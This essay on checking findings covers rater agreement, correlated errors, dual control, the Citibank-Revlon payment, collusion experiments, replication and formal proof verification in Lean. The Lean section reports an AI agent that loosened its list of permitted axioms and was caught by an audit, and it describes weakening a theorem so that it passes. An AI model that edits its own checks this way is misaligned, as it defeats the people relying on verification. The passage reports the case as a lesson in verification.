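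If r is 0.5, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67. Four raters per item raise it to 0.80, and five more, nine in total, raise it to 0.90. A reliability of 0.80 means that if another four similar raters scored the same items, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.80.

A single-rater reliability of 0.5 is realistic for difficult judgments. Cortes and Lawrence analysed about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, they found that half of the variation in scores reflected views shared by reviewers of the same paper and the rest reflected individual opinion.

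Averages of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 between two committees according to the formula, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with their estimate of 0.5, but that estimate is for single reviewers, and averages should agree more closely. The correlation may have been lower than predicted because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and came to share some views that were particular to that committee. High agreement within a team that discusses its work may therefore overstate how well its verdicts would match those of outsiders.

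The Spearman-Brown formula equals the formula for the effective number of checks multiplied by r, except that r is now the correlation between the raters' scores rather than their errors. This correlation rises when raters recognize the same truth, but also when they share a misconception. If they share a misconception, nine raters with a combined reliability of 0.90 will be consistently wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

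Suppose two checkers both believe that any crash is a security vulnerability, and they apply this rule without error. They will agree on every report of a crash, so their kappa is 1, but they will also approve every crash that is only an ordinary bug. Cortes and Lawrence give a similar example, in which two committees accept papers based on the number of references, so their decisions are consistent but wrong.

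Disagreement is more informative when a finding is simply true or false, because one of the two checkers must be wrong. In the first example, the checkers split on 100 findings, so at least 100 of their 2,000 verdicts are wrong, and their average error rate is at least 5%. They could be right about all 900 findings they agree on, or wrong about all of them, so agreement figures alone are compatible with any average error rate from 5% to 95%.

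An organization can narrow that range by mixing reference cases, which it already knows to be true or false, into the checkers' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. It needs both kinds because the rate at which a checker rejects true findings can differ widely from the rate at which they confirm false ones. It should also count how often two checkers are wrong about the same case. With 200 false reference cases and the error rates used earlier, two checkers would both approve about two of the cases if their errors were independent, but ten or eleven in the common-cause example.

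Ruling out rare shared errors takes many reference cases. If none of n false cases fools both checkers, the organization can be 95% confident that the true rate of shared errors on false cases is below about 3 ÷ n. It would need about 750 false cases with no joint approvals to show that the rate is below the 0.4% that the earlier example required for 99.9% certainty. The cases also have to resemble real findings, and their answers should come from better evidence than the checkers have, because answers supplied by two earlier checkers would include any mistakes those two shared.

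In a systematic review, scientists search databases for every study on a question and screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the relevant ones. The usual standard is for two people to screen independently. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, compared one person's choices with those of a full screening in 23 cases. Single screeners missed a median of 5% of relevant studies (range 0% to 58%). The median was 3% for experienced screeners and 13% for less experienced ones.

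When researchers recalculated the results of seven screenings without the missed studies, the findings changed substantially in three, all done by the same less experienced person. But most of the evaluations defined a relevant study as one that double screening had found, so they did not count a study as missed if both screeners had overlooked it.

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomized trial in which single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If a pair misses a study only when both members do, pairs of independent screeners would have missed 1.8%. The difference implies a dependence of about 6% on the THERP scale from nuclear safety, close to the 5% that the scale defines as low dependence. However, the trial's margins of error are too wide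 to rule out full independence.

Pairs do much worse when the evidence is poor. In one review that Affengruber and colleagues describe, two-person screening wrongly excluded 11 of 134 relevant publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The reviewers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of studies already included. A third person reading the same abstracts would probably have missed most of them too.

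### Estimating error rates without known answers

When an organization has no reference cases, it can try to estimate each checker's error rates from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records in which nobody knows the true answer. It treats the truth of each finding as unknown and alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in full:

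1. Using a first guess at the base rate and each checker's error rates, calculate the probability that each finding is true, given the verdicts on it.
2. Use those probabilities to update the base rate and error rates. If a finding is 90% likely to be true, a checker who rejected it receives nine-tenths of a wrongful rejection.

The analyst repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. A checker who often disagrees with colleagues who mostly agree with each other gets a high estimated error rate, which makes that checker's verdicts count for less.

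Without other information, an analyst needs at least three checkers to estimate each checker's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of findings that are true. Each checker has two error rates, so three checkers leave seven unknowns. Their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers because they must add up to 100%. Two checkers supply only three numbers for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three or more annotators are enough if their verdicts carry some information and their errors are independent. The analyst must also assume that checkers tend to confirm true findings more often than false ones, because swapping "true" and "false" would fit the verdicts equally well.

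The estimates are wrong if the checkers' errors are correlated. With three checkers in the common-cause example, the Dawid-Skene method would estimate each checker's false-confirmation rate at 5.3% instead of 10%, and the base rate at 81% instead of 80%, even with unlimited verdicts. It would then estimate that a finding confirmed by all three has a 99.996% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 98.56%. Among 100,000 such findings, it would predict about four false ones, but there would be more than 1,400.

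The method makes this mistake because a false finding that all three checkers believe gets the same three confirmations as a true one. The analyst could not detect the error from the verdicts, since the wrong estimates reproduce the frequency of every pattern of verdicts exactly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same weakness when the judges are AI models. The method's estimated upper limit on how often two models agree on a false claim can be lower than the rate the researchers measured.

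Medical researchers use similar methods to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that errors can coincide because two tests measure the same substance or because all tests tend to miss mild cases. More elaborate models can account for such links, but the analyst needs to know which tests are linked. Even so, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports a simulation in which wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An organization without reference cases may therefore learn more from the Dawid-Skene method than from assuming that its senior checker is always right, provided it doesn't rely on the near-certain results the method produces.

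The method also requires each finding to have one right answer. When people legitimately disagree, it treats those in the minority as incompetent. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations.

### Google's study of raters per item

The difference between error and legitimate disagreement also affects how many people should judge each item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research study of how to divide a fixed number of human ratings. With 1,000 ratings, a team could have one person rate each of 1,000 items or 20 people rate each of 50.

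The researchers fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. The toxicity data contain 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people. The simulator generated human reference ratings and the outputs of two AI models, one that matched the human ratings and one that deviated from them at random. The researchers then varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and tested whether the comparison reliably identified the better model.

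Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. But the result depends on what the comparison measures:

- **Majority label.** If the question is how often a model matches the majority answer, rating more items generally helps more than adding raters. In four of the five datasets in *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), the smallest sufficient set of ratings had only one or two raters per item. The exception was a set of job tweets with 12 possible answers.
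- **Range of opinion.** If the question is how closely a model reproduces the whole spread of answers, more raters per item help. The smallest sufficient sets had between 40 and 240 raters per item, though they never needed more than 1,000 ratings in total.

The majority result applies to findings that are simply true or false, but it concerns averages over many items. It suggests that an organization estimating what share of an AI system's findings are true should have 1,000 findings checked once rather than 200 checked five times. The organization would still have to correct for checkers' errors. If 11% of findings were true, checkers who confirm 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones would confirm 19% of all findings. The study did not test how many people should check a particular finding before someone acts on it, so it doesn't show that one checker is enough. The range-of-opinion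 result is more useful for severity ratings, which can differ because people use the same software in different ways.

Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, and their simulator treated ratings of different items as independent. In practice, the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for this by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

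## Dual control in banking and cryptography

Banks and the operators of cryptographic keys have long required more than one person to approve an action. Their usual rule is dual control, which requires two authorized people so that neither can act alone. Its main purpose is to stop people from misusing their authority, and it is much less effective against a mistake that everyone involved believes. Organizations may still be tempted to copy it for checking AI findings, because it is familiar and auditors know how to inspect it.

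### Entering and approving a payment

In a bank, dual control usually separates the employee who enters a payment from the one who approves it. The first types in the recipient's account, the amount and the date, and the software holds the payment as pending. A second employee compares it with the customer's instruction and either approves it or sends it back. The software records which user account performed each step and refuses an approval from the one that entered the payment. In a well-designed system, changing the amount or the recipient also cancels any approval, so the altered payment has to be approved again.

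This separation fails if colleagues share passwords, because the software can distinguish only accounts, not the people using them. The second employee can catch a mistyped amount by checking the form against the customer's instruction, but will probably miss a plausible error if they read only the completed form.

### Dividing a cryptographic key

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder decrypt or sign data. Dual control alone protects a key poorly, because if two people open a safe together and read the key inside, either can memorize or copy it and use it alone later. Organizations that manage keys therefore add split knowledge, in which each person holds a part of the key that reveals nothing about the whole. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires both when staff handle keys in readable form.

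Cutting the key in half would not achieve this. The holder of one half of a 128-bit key would have only 2^64 possibilities left to try instead of 2^128. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids the problem and also works when some of the holders are absent. To share a secret s among n people so that any k of them can recover it, a dealer chooses a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random:

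f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The secret is f(0), where f is a polynomial of degree k − 1 or lower. Person 1 receives f(1), person 2 receives f(2), and so on. Only one such polynomial passes through any k of these points, so any k people can reconstruct f and calculate the secret. If only k − 1 people combine their points, every possible secret still fits equally well.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Since k is 2, the polynomial is a straight line. The dealer picks a random slope of 3, which gives f(x) = 7 + 3x. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 11:

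- Person 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10.
- Person 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Person 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

If persons 1 and 2 meet, they can find the slope by subtracting person 1's share from person 2's. 2 − 10 is −8, which is the same as 3 when only remainders count. They then subtract the slope from person 1's share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Person 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope.

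The method guarantees that at least two shareholders took part, but not that the number they recover is correct. If person 2 misreads the share as 3, the pair calculates a slope of 4 and a secret of 6, and nothing in their arithmetic reveals the mistake. Person 3's share would reveal it, because the three points would not lie on one line. But if the dealer typed 8 instead of 7, all three shares would be consistent and every pair would recover 8.

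### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a security extension adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Trust in these signatures starts from a single key, the root key signing key (KSK). People usually gather four times a year to use it, according to *Root KSK Ceremonies* by IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. In a typical ceremony, they sign a set of working keys, which sign the top level of the DNS for three months.

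The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by a community representative who takes part in the signing, explains that outsiders witness it to maintain public trust.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets a minimum attendance of thirteen people. An administrator performs most of the steps in a script while an internal witness records any departure from it. A second administrator and a second witness ensure that nobody is alone in the ceremony room when the first two enter the safe room. Two controllers open separate safes, one containing the devices and the other the credentials that activate them. Three cryptographic officers, who are not IANA staff, supply three of the seven smart cards issued for a device. The other four attendees are a member of the key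 operations team, a system administrator, an outside auditor and a representative of the company that maintains the working keys.

Any three of the seven cards can activate the device, so it still works if up to four are lost, but a thief with two cannot activate it. IANA tries to have at least four officers present in case one cannot complete the task. If each officer had a 10% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, a ceremony with three officers would fail 27% of the time and one with four about 5% of the time.

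IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires the officers to come from separate organizations with no affiliation to Verisign, ICANN (the nonprofit responsible for the DNS root) or ICANN's affiliate PTI, so no single employer can order three officers to use the key. Officers have also come from many countries, which makes it harder for one government or criminal group to coerce enough of them. The disadvantage is that they have to travel. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one ceremony covered nine months of working keys instead of three, and the next took place in February 2021.

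The US government considered an even more distributed design in 2008. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* shows the root key divided into shares held by two or more organizations, some or all of which would have to cooperate to sign. In the design now in use, each device contains the whole key and the officers' cards activate it.

A ceremony can establish that the right people used the key and followed the script, but not how the rest of the internet will respond. The current root key dates from a ceremony in April 2024. Its operators published it in January 2025, giving others time to prepare, and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, but that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems. The announcement followed monitoring, which produced evidence that was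 not available at the ceremony.

Payment approval, split keys and the root ceremony all protect against one person who is dishonest, coerced or careless. The root ceremony can withstand two such officers. None of these controls protects against a false belief shared by all the people required.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon took out a seven-year, $1.8 billion loan. Citibank administered it, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided for administrative convenience to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. Citibank was supposed to send only that interest.

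The easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Citibank's staff intended to send the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so it would stay in the bank, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). But because most Flexcube payments went to outside parties, the software sent money out of the bank unless someone overrode that default.

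Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered it in Flexcube, a Wipro team manager reviewed it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Jesse Furman, the judge who tried the case, found that keeping the principal inside the bank required entering the wash account in three separate fields. All three people believed one field was enough. A warning on the screen stated that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

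Citibank therefore sent the lenders the full principal out of its own money, three years before the loan was due. It discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused. Revlon appeared deeply insolvent, and parts of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value, so these lenders were unlikely to be repaid in full otherwise.

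Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money, relying on a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken repayment. The appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022 because they had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to the case record in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

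Nobody in this chain tried to steal anything, and the three approvals left a clear record of who had authorized the payment. The approvals failed because all three people misunderstood the fields in the same way, a common-cause error that a fourth approver from the same team would probably have made too.

A different kind of check could have caught the mistake. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so comparing that amount with the outgoing payment would have shown a gap of roughly $894 million. A small test transaction could have shown where Flexcube sent the principal.

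An error at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, did later come to light this way. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught it 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later. The third employee had different evidence from the first two, which probably mattered more than being the third to look.

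### When the second person joins in

Dual control can also fail if the second person joins in the wrongdoing. If 1 official in 20 takes bribes and officials decide independently, both members of a random pair would take bribes in only 1 case in 400. Economists have tested whether people in pairs decide independently, using games in which cheating earns money.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) recruited 192 people in Munich. In each round a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then pay 4 units to give the briber a favour worth 16, at a cost of 24 to the public. The public was either other participants or the aid organization Doctors Without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, so an official who granted the favour could hope for more bribes.

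In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately, then saw each other's choice and chose again if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if that failed, the honest option took effect. Each official could therefore veto a corrupt deal, yet the success rate of corrupt deals rose from 25% with one official to between 42% and 47% with two. With bribes held constant, adding a second independent official should not have raised the rate, and if all officials were equally corruptible, it should have fallen to about 6%.

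Schikora attributes the increase to pairs being better at finding the strategy that earned them the most over ten rounds, and the messages they exchanged support this. Where two officials had to split the money, larger bribes may explain part of the increase, because bribers offered about 4.2 units on average, compared with 3.2 to a single official. Where each official received the full tripled amount, the average offer was 3.6, only slightly more than to a single official, yet the success rate was 47%.

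In an experiment by Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch, two potential bribers both had to agree to pay and could not talk to each other, according to Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018). The requirement had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The experiment differed from Schikora's both in who made the joint decision and in whether they could talk, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

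Horten, a student at the University of Passau, tried to isolate the effect of talking. Pairs of officials decided whether to accept a bribe, and some could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted 50% of the bribes without chat and 52% with it. Both officials accepted 25% of the time without chat, as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5), and 41% of the time with it. This implies that chat raised the correlation between their decisions from about zero to nearly 0.6. The exact figures are uncertain because this was a small seminar project that rewarded its 177 participants with snacks, and the same people made several decisions. Still, the results illustrate how conversation can remove much of the protection of a second approval without making either person more willing to take a bribe.

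Pairs also lie more when both people profit. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment in *Corrupt Collaboration*, one person privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported. Both earned money only if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds, but these pairs reported matches in 81.5%. People who made both rolls themselves reported matches in 54.9%. When the second player received a fixed €1 instead, pairs reported matches in about 42% of rounds, roughly half as often but still more than honest pairs would.

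In these die games, the money came from the experimenter's budget, so participants may have felt that cheating hurt nobody. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2020), in *Are groups really more dishonest than individuals?*, tested this by having people watch a video of a die roll and report the number. Higher reports usually earned more. Groups of three could chat and had to report the same number to earn anything. In some versions, every extra euro for a participant meant one euro less for a local charity whose members perform as clowns for children in hospital. In one of these versions, the charity also received the participants' anonymized decisions and messages.

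| Who loses from a false report | Individuals who over-reported | Groups that over-reported |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 40% | 67% |
| The charity | 37% | 43% |
| The charity, which also sees the decisions | 27% | 28% |

Groups were more dishonest than individuals only when no outside victim was named. When the charity was named as the victim, group members made fewer arguments for cheating in their chats. Each percentage comes from about 30 individuals or groups, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

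A named victim doesn't always have this effect. In Schikora's experiment, corruption did not differ significantly between sessions where Doctors Without Borders lost money and sessions where other participants did. But the comparison involved few groups, and the bribery game lasted ten rounds, which gave players time to build a profitable relationship. Castillo and colleagues gave participants five minutes to read about the charity beforehand, which may have made the harm feel more real.

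### Authorizing an action and checking a claim

Suppose an AI system reports a flaw in a company's software and proposes a patch, and two engineers must approve any change. Their signatures establish that no single engineer installed the patch alone, but not that the flaw exists or that the patch fixes it. One patch in curl's November batch would have introduced a vulnerability, and two engineers who trusted the AI's explanation could have approved it while fully complying with dual control.

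The company therefore needs a separate check of the claim by someone who has evidence that could contradict it, such as the documentation or a test of the patched program. The people who authorize the change can then consider the result. The number of signatures an action needs depends mainly on how much damage one dishonest or coerced employee could do. The number of checks on the claim depends on the base rate, how harmful each kind of error would be and how likely the checkers are to share a mistake. An obviously real flaw in a critical payment system might need one check of the claim and three signatures on the change, while a doubtful finding that leads only to an easily reversed change might need several checks and one signature.

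The bribery and die-rolling experiments suggest precautions for both groups. If two employees share a bonus for each accepted finding, the second has a reason to go along with the first. Paying the second the same for a rejection as for an approval removes that incentive, though people may still put less effort into a check when they share responsibility for it. Having both employees record their verdicts before they talk also preserves evidence of any disagreement.

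Threshold rules such as three of seven are convenient for authorization because any large enough group can approve, but they can be dangerous for deciding whether a claim is true. Suppose a company has five independent checkers, each of whom wrongly confirms 10% of false findings, and requires two confirmations. If the company assigns two particular checkers to each finding, both will confirm 1% of false findings. If the person submitting a finding can keep asking until any two of the five confirm it, about 8% of false findings will be confirmed.

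An officer who misses a root-key ceremony provides no evidence that the others are doing anything wrong, so the ceremony can proceed without that person, but a checker who examines a finding and rejects it has provided evidence that it is false. A company can prevent people from ignoring rejections and looking for new checkers until they have enough approvals by assigning checkers in advance, or by recording every verdict and sending any finding with a rejection to arbitration.

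## Replication, re-execution and machine-checked proof

When faulty data or code misleads several checkers at once, another check helps only if it doesn't rely on the faulty part.

### Ways to produce new evidence

Suppose an AI system searches a hospital's records and finds that patients who take a certain drug have fewer strokes. The table lists six ways to check this finding. Those further down generally share fewer assumptions with the original analysis.

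| Check | What changes | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it would repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Only the run itself | A mistyped result | A bug in the code |
| Ask the same model again | The model's random choices | A slip in one line of reasoning | A misconception from its training |
| Ask another lab's model | The model | A weakness peculiar to the first model | An error common in the text both learned from |
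| Reanalyse the data | The analyst and the method | An odd choice of which patients to exclude | Wrong entries in the records |
| Repeat the study | The patients | A chance pattern in the first hospital | Doctors everywhere giving the drug to healthier patients |
| Use another method, such as a randomized trial | The data and the design | Doctors' choice of patients | A poor definition of stroke that both studies use |

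The positions of the two AI checks apply when the models only reread the evidence. If a model runs a new experiment, the check's value depends mostly on that experiment.

Asking the same model again provides weak evidence when the mistake comes from the model's training or from how someone posed the question. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project to write statistical learning theory in a form that a computer can check. It reports that three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's self-review before a person exposed them by constructing counterexamples.

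### How often published results replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported statistically significant results, only 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated.

A larger project, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and covered the social and behavioural sciences. It studied reruns, reanalyses and replications separately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For the replications, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, with success defined as a statistically significant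 result in the original direction.

That figure depends heavily on the definition of success, with thirteen definitions giving rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers replicate only positive results, because a study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to report a positive result. A failed replication therefore doesn't prove a claim false, since the effect may be real but smaller than first reported.

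An AI system that tests thousands of hypotheses and reports the strongest creates the same bias. Rereading its report is unlikely to reveal how much of a result is due to luck. SCORE found no reliable way to tell in advance which papers would fail to replicate, according to *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn’t replicate* (2026).

### When a replication changes the most

Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of success if the claim is true and a 2.5% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.90 ÷ 0.025 = 36. A failure divides them by 0.975 ÷ 0.10 = 9.75.

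| Probability before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 48% |

A successful replication raises the probability of a doubtful claim from 10% to 80%, but it adds less than ten points to a claim that already stood at 90%. For the likely claim, a failure would be more informative because it would cut the probability to about half. An organization that would act at 90% anyway gains from the replication only if it is prepared to stop when the replication fails. A claim that starts at 1% is still probably false after one successful replication.

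The factor of 36 is correct only if false claims succeed by chance alone. If the replication copies a biased design that makes 5% of the false claims succeed, the factor falls to about 12, and a success raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to only about 58%.

### The two-trial rule for new drugs

For more than half a century, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expected replication in the form of two adequate and well-controlled trials showing that a drug worked. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the requirement dates from the 1960s and was meant to stop a useless drug from being approved by chance.

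A common threshold for a positive trial is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which a useless drug passes by chance one time in 40. If two trials are independent, the chance that it passes both is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. Requiring both trials to be positive also rejects 19% of effective drugs if each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

If both trials share a flaw, the one-in-1,600 figure can be far too optimistic. For instance, patients might guess from the side effects that they are taking the real drug and report feeling better for that reason. Suppose that 1% of useless drugs pass both trials because of a shared flaw, while each trial's overall false-positive rate stays at 2.5%. The common-cause formula then gives a joint false-positive rate of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01515² = 0.0102, or about one in 98, and a third trial with the same flaw would barely lower that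 rate.

The calculation also assumes the company ran only two trials. If it ran five and needed any two to be positive, a useless drug would qualify about 0.6% of the time, nearly ten times as often.

US law has allowed drug approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. In February 2026, two FDA leaders made this the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The confirmatory evidence can come from research on how the drug works, animal studies, related diseases, similar drugs, ordinary medical care or a second trial, which the FDA may still request. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. The change should matter most for common diseases, according to AJMC, because drugs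 for cancers and rare diseases already won approval this way more often.

Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial is now only one of several ways for drug developers to establish credibility. The table of checks partly supports this argument, because a different kind of evidence may avoid a flaw that a second trial would repeat.

Critics object both to the policy and to how the FDA introduced it. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced it. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills wants the agency to hold all new products to rigorous and consistent standards.

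The main statistical question is how many useless drugs the confirmatory evidence would screen out. To match an independent second trial, it would have to stop 39 of every 40 useless drugs that passed the first. Evidence about a drug's mechanism may fall well short of that. Companies usually choose which drugs to test partly because their mechanisms are plausible, so nearly every drug that reaches a trial, useful or not, will have some such evidence.

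### The faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 physicists on OPERA, an experiment at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The particles had travelled some 730 kilometres from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team still believed the result after "checking and rechecking" (New Electronics, *Neutrinos do not exceed speed of light, latest experiment shows*), and published it so that others could examine it.

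In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos but the same timing equipment, and the neutrinos again seemed to arrive early.

In February 2012 the team announced two possible faults. A clock component might have made the flight time look too long, and a bad connection in a fibre-optic cable might have made it look too short, according to Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012). The cable carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector underground. When the physicists refitted the cable, the signal's travel time changed by about as much as the neutrinos had appeared to be early.

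The next month ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, reported that neutrinos from the same short-pulse beam travelled at a speed consistent with that of light. Its timing system was partly different from OPERA's, according to Wikipedia's *2011 OPERA faster-than-light neutrino anomaly*. By June four experiments, including OPERA after its correction, had measured speeds consistent with that of light, and CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) attributes the original result to OPERA's faulty timing system.

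OPERA's physicists had reanalysed their data and collected more, but every measurement passed through the same cable. The stated margin of error could not account for a fault nobody knew about.

### What a proof checker verifies

A reader can overlook a wrong step in a mathematical proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

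Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A relatively small program called the kernel checks whether each proof follows from the definitions and axioms. It applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so a persuasive explanation can't make it accept a proof with a gap.

People still have to check which axioms the proof uses. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will provisionally accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, so a missing step or an axiom the author added shows up as an extra entry.

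Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't reveal an assumption that the author put into the theorem. Someone who can't prove a difficult step can change "A is true" to "if this step holds, A is true". Lean will correctly accept the second theorem, with a clean list of axioms, although it proves less than intended. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) notes that catching such assumptions takes other checks and mathematical review. In that project, an AI agent once loosened the list of permitted axioms, and another audit detected the change 14 minutes later.

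A safer procedure is for a trusted person to write the theorem in a separate file before the AI system proves it. Lean's comparator tool then tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. Lean's manual recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

### Mistaken formal statements

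Even a trusted person can get the statement of a theorem wrong. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao's project on prime numbers needed an inequality containing n^(3/2). An AI tool translated the formula into Lean, which treated 3/2 as whole-number division and rounded it down to 1. AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the resulting inequality, which contained n^1 instead. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, because it had "looked" right.

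Tao pointed out that someone would eventually have caught the mistake when trying to use the inequality in a later step. A project's final theorem lacks this protection because no later step depends on it.

Other mistakes can make a theorem trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes translations that leave out a condition, use the wrong kind of number or make a theorem vacuous. A theorem about "every even number that is also odd" is vacuous because no such numbers exist, so Lean will accept any conclusion about them.

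*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how often experts make such mistakes. Over ten months, the team translated the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and people experienced in Lean reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran three AI audits, the first and third with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the second with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.

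The audits exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%), and the team confirmed and fixed them. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as published because its paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has found another mistranslation since the team released the dataset. The team reports only combined results, so it is unclear how much the second lab's model added.

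These audits did much better than the self-reviews in *AI4SLT*. The models and tasks differed, but the instructions may also have helped. Browning and colleagues advised the models to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs, either of which could show that a statement was wrong.

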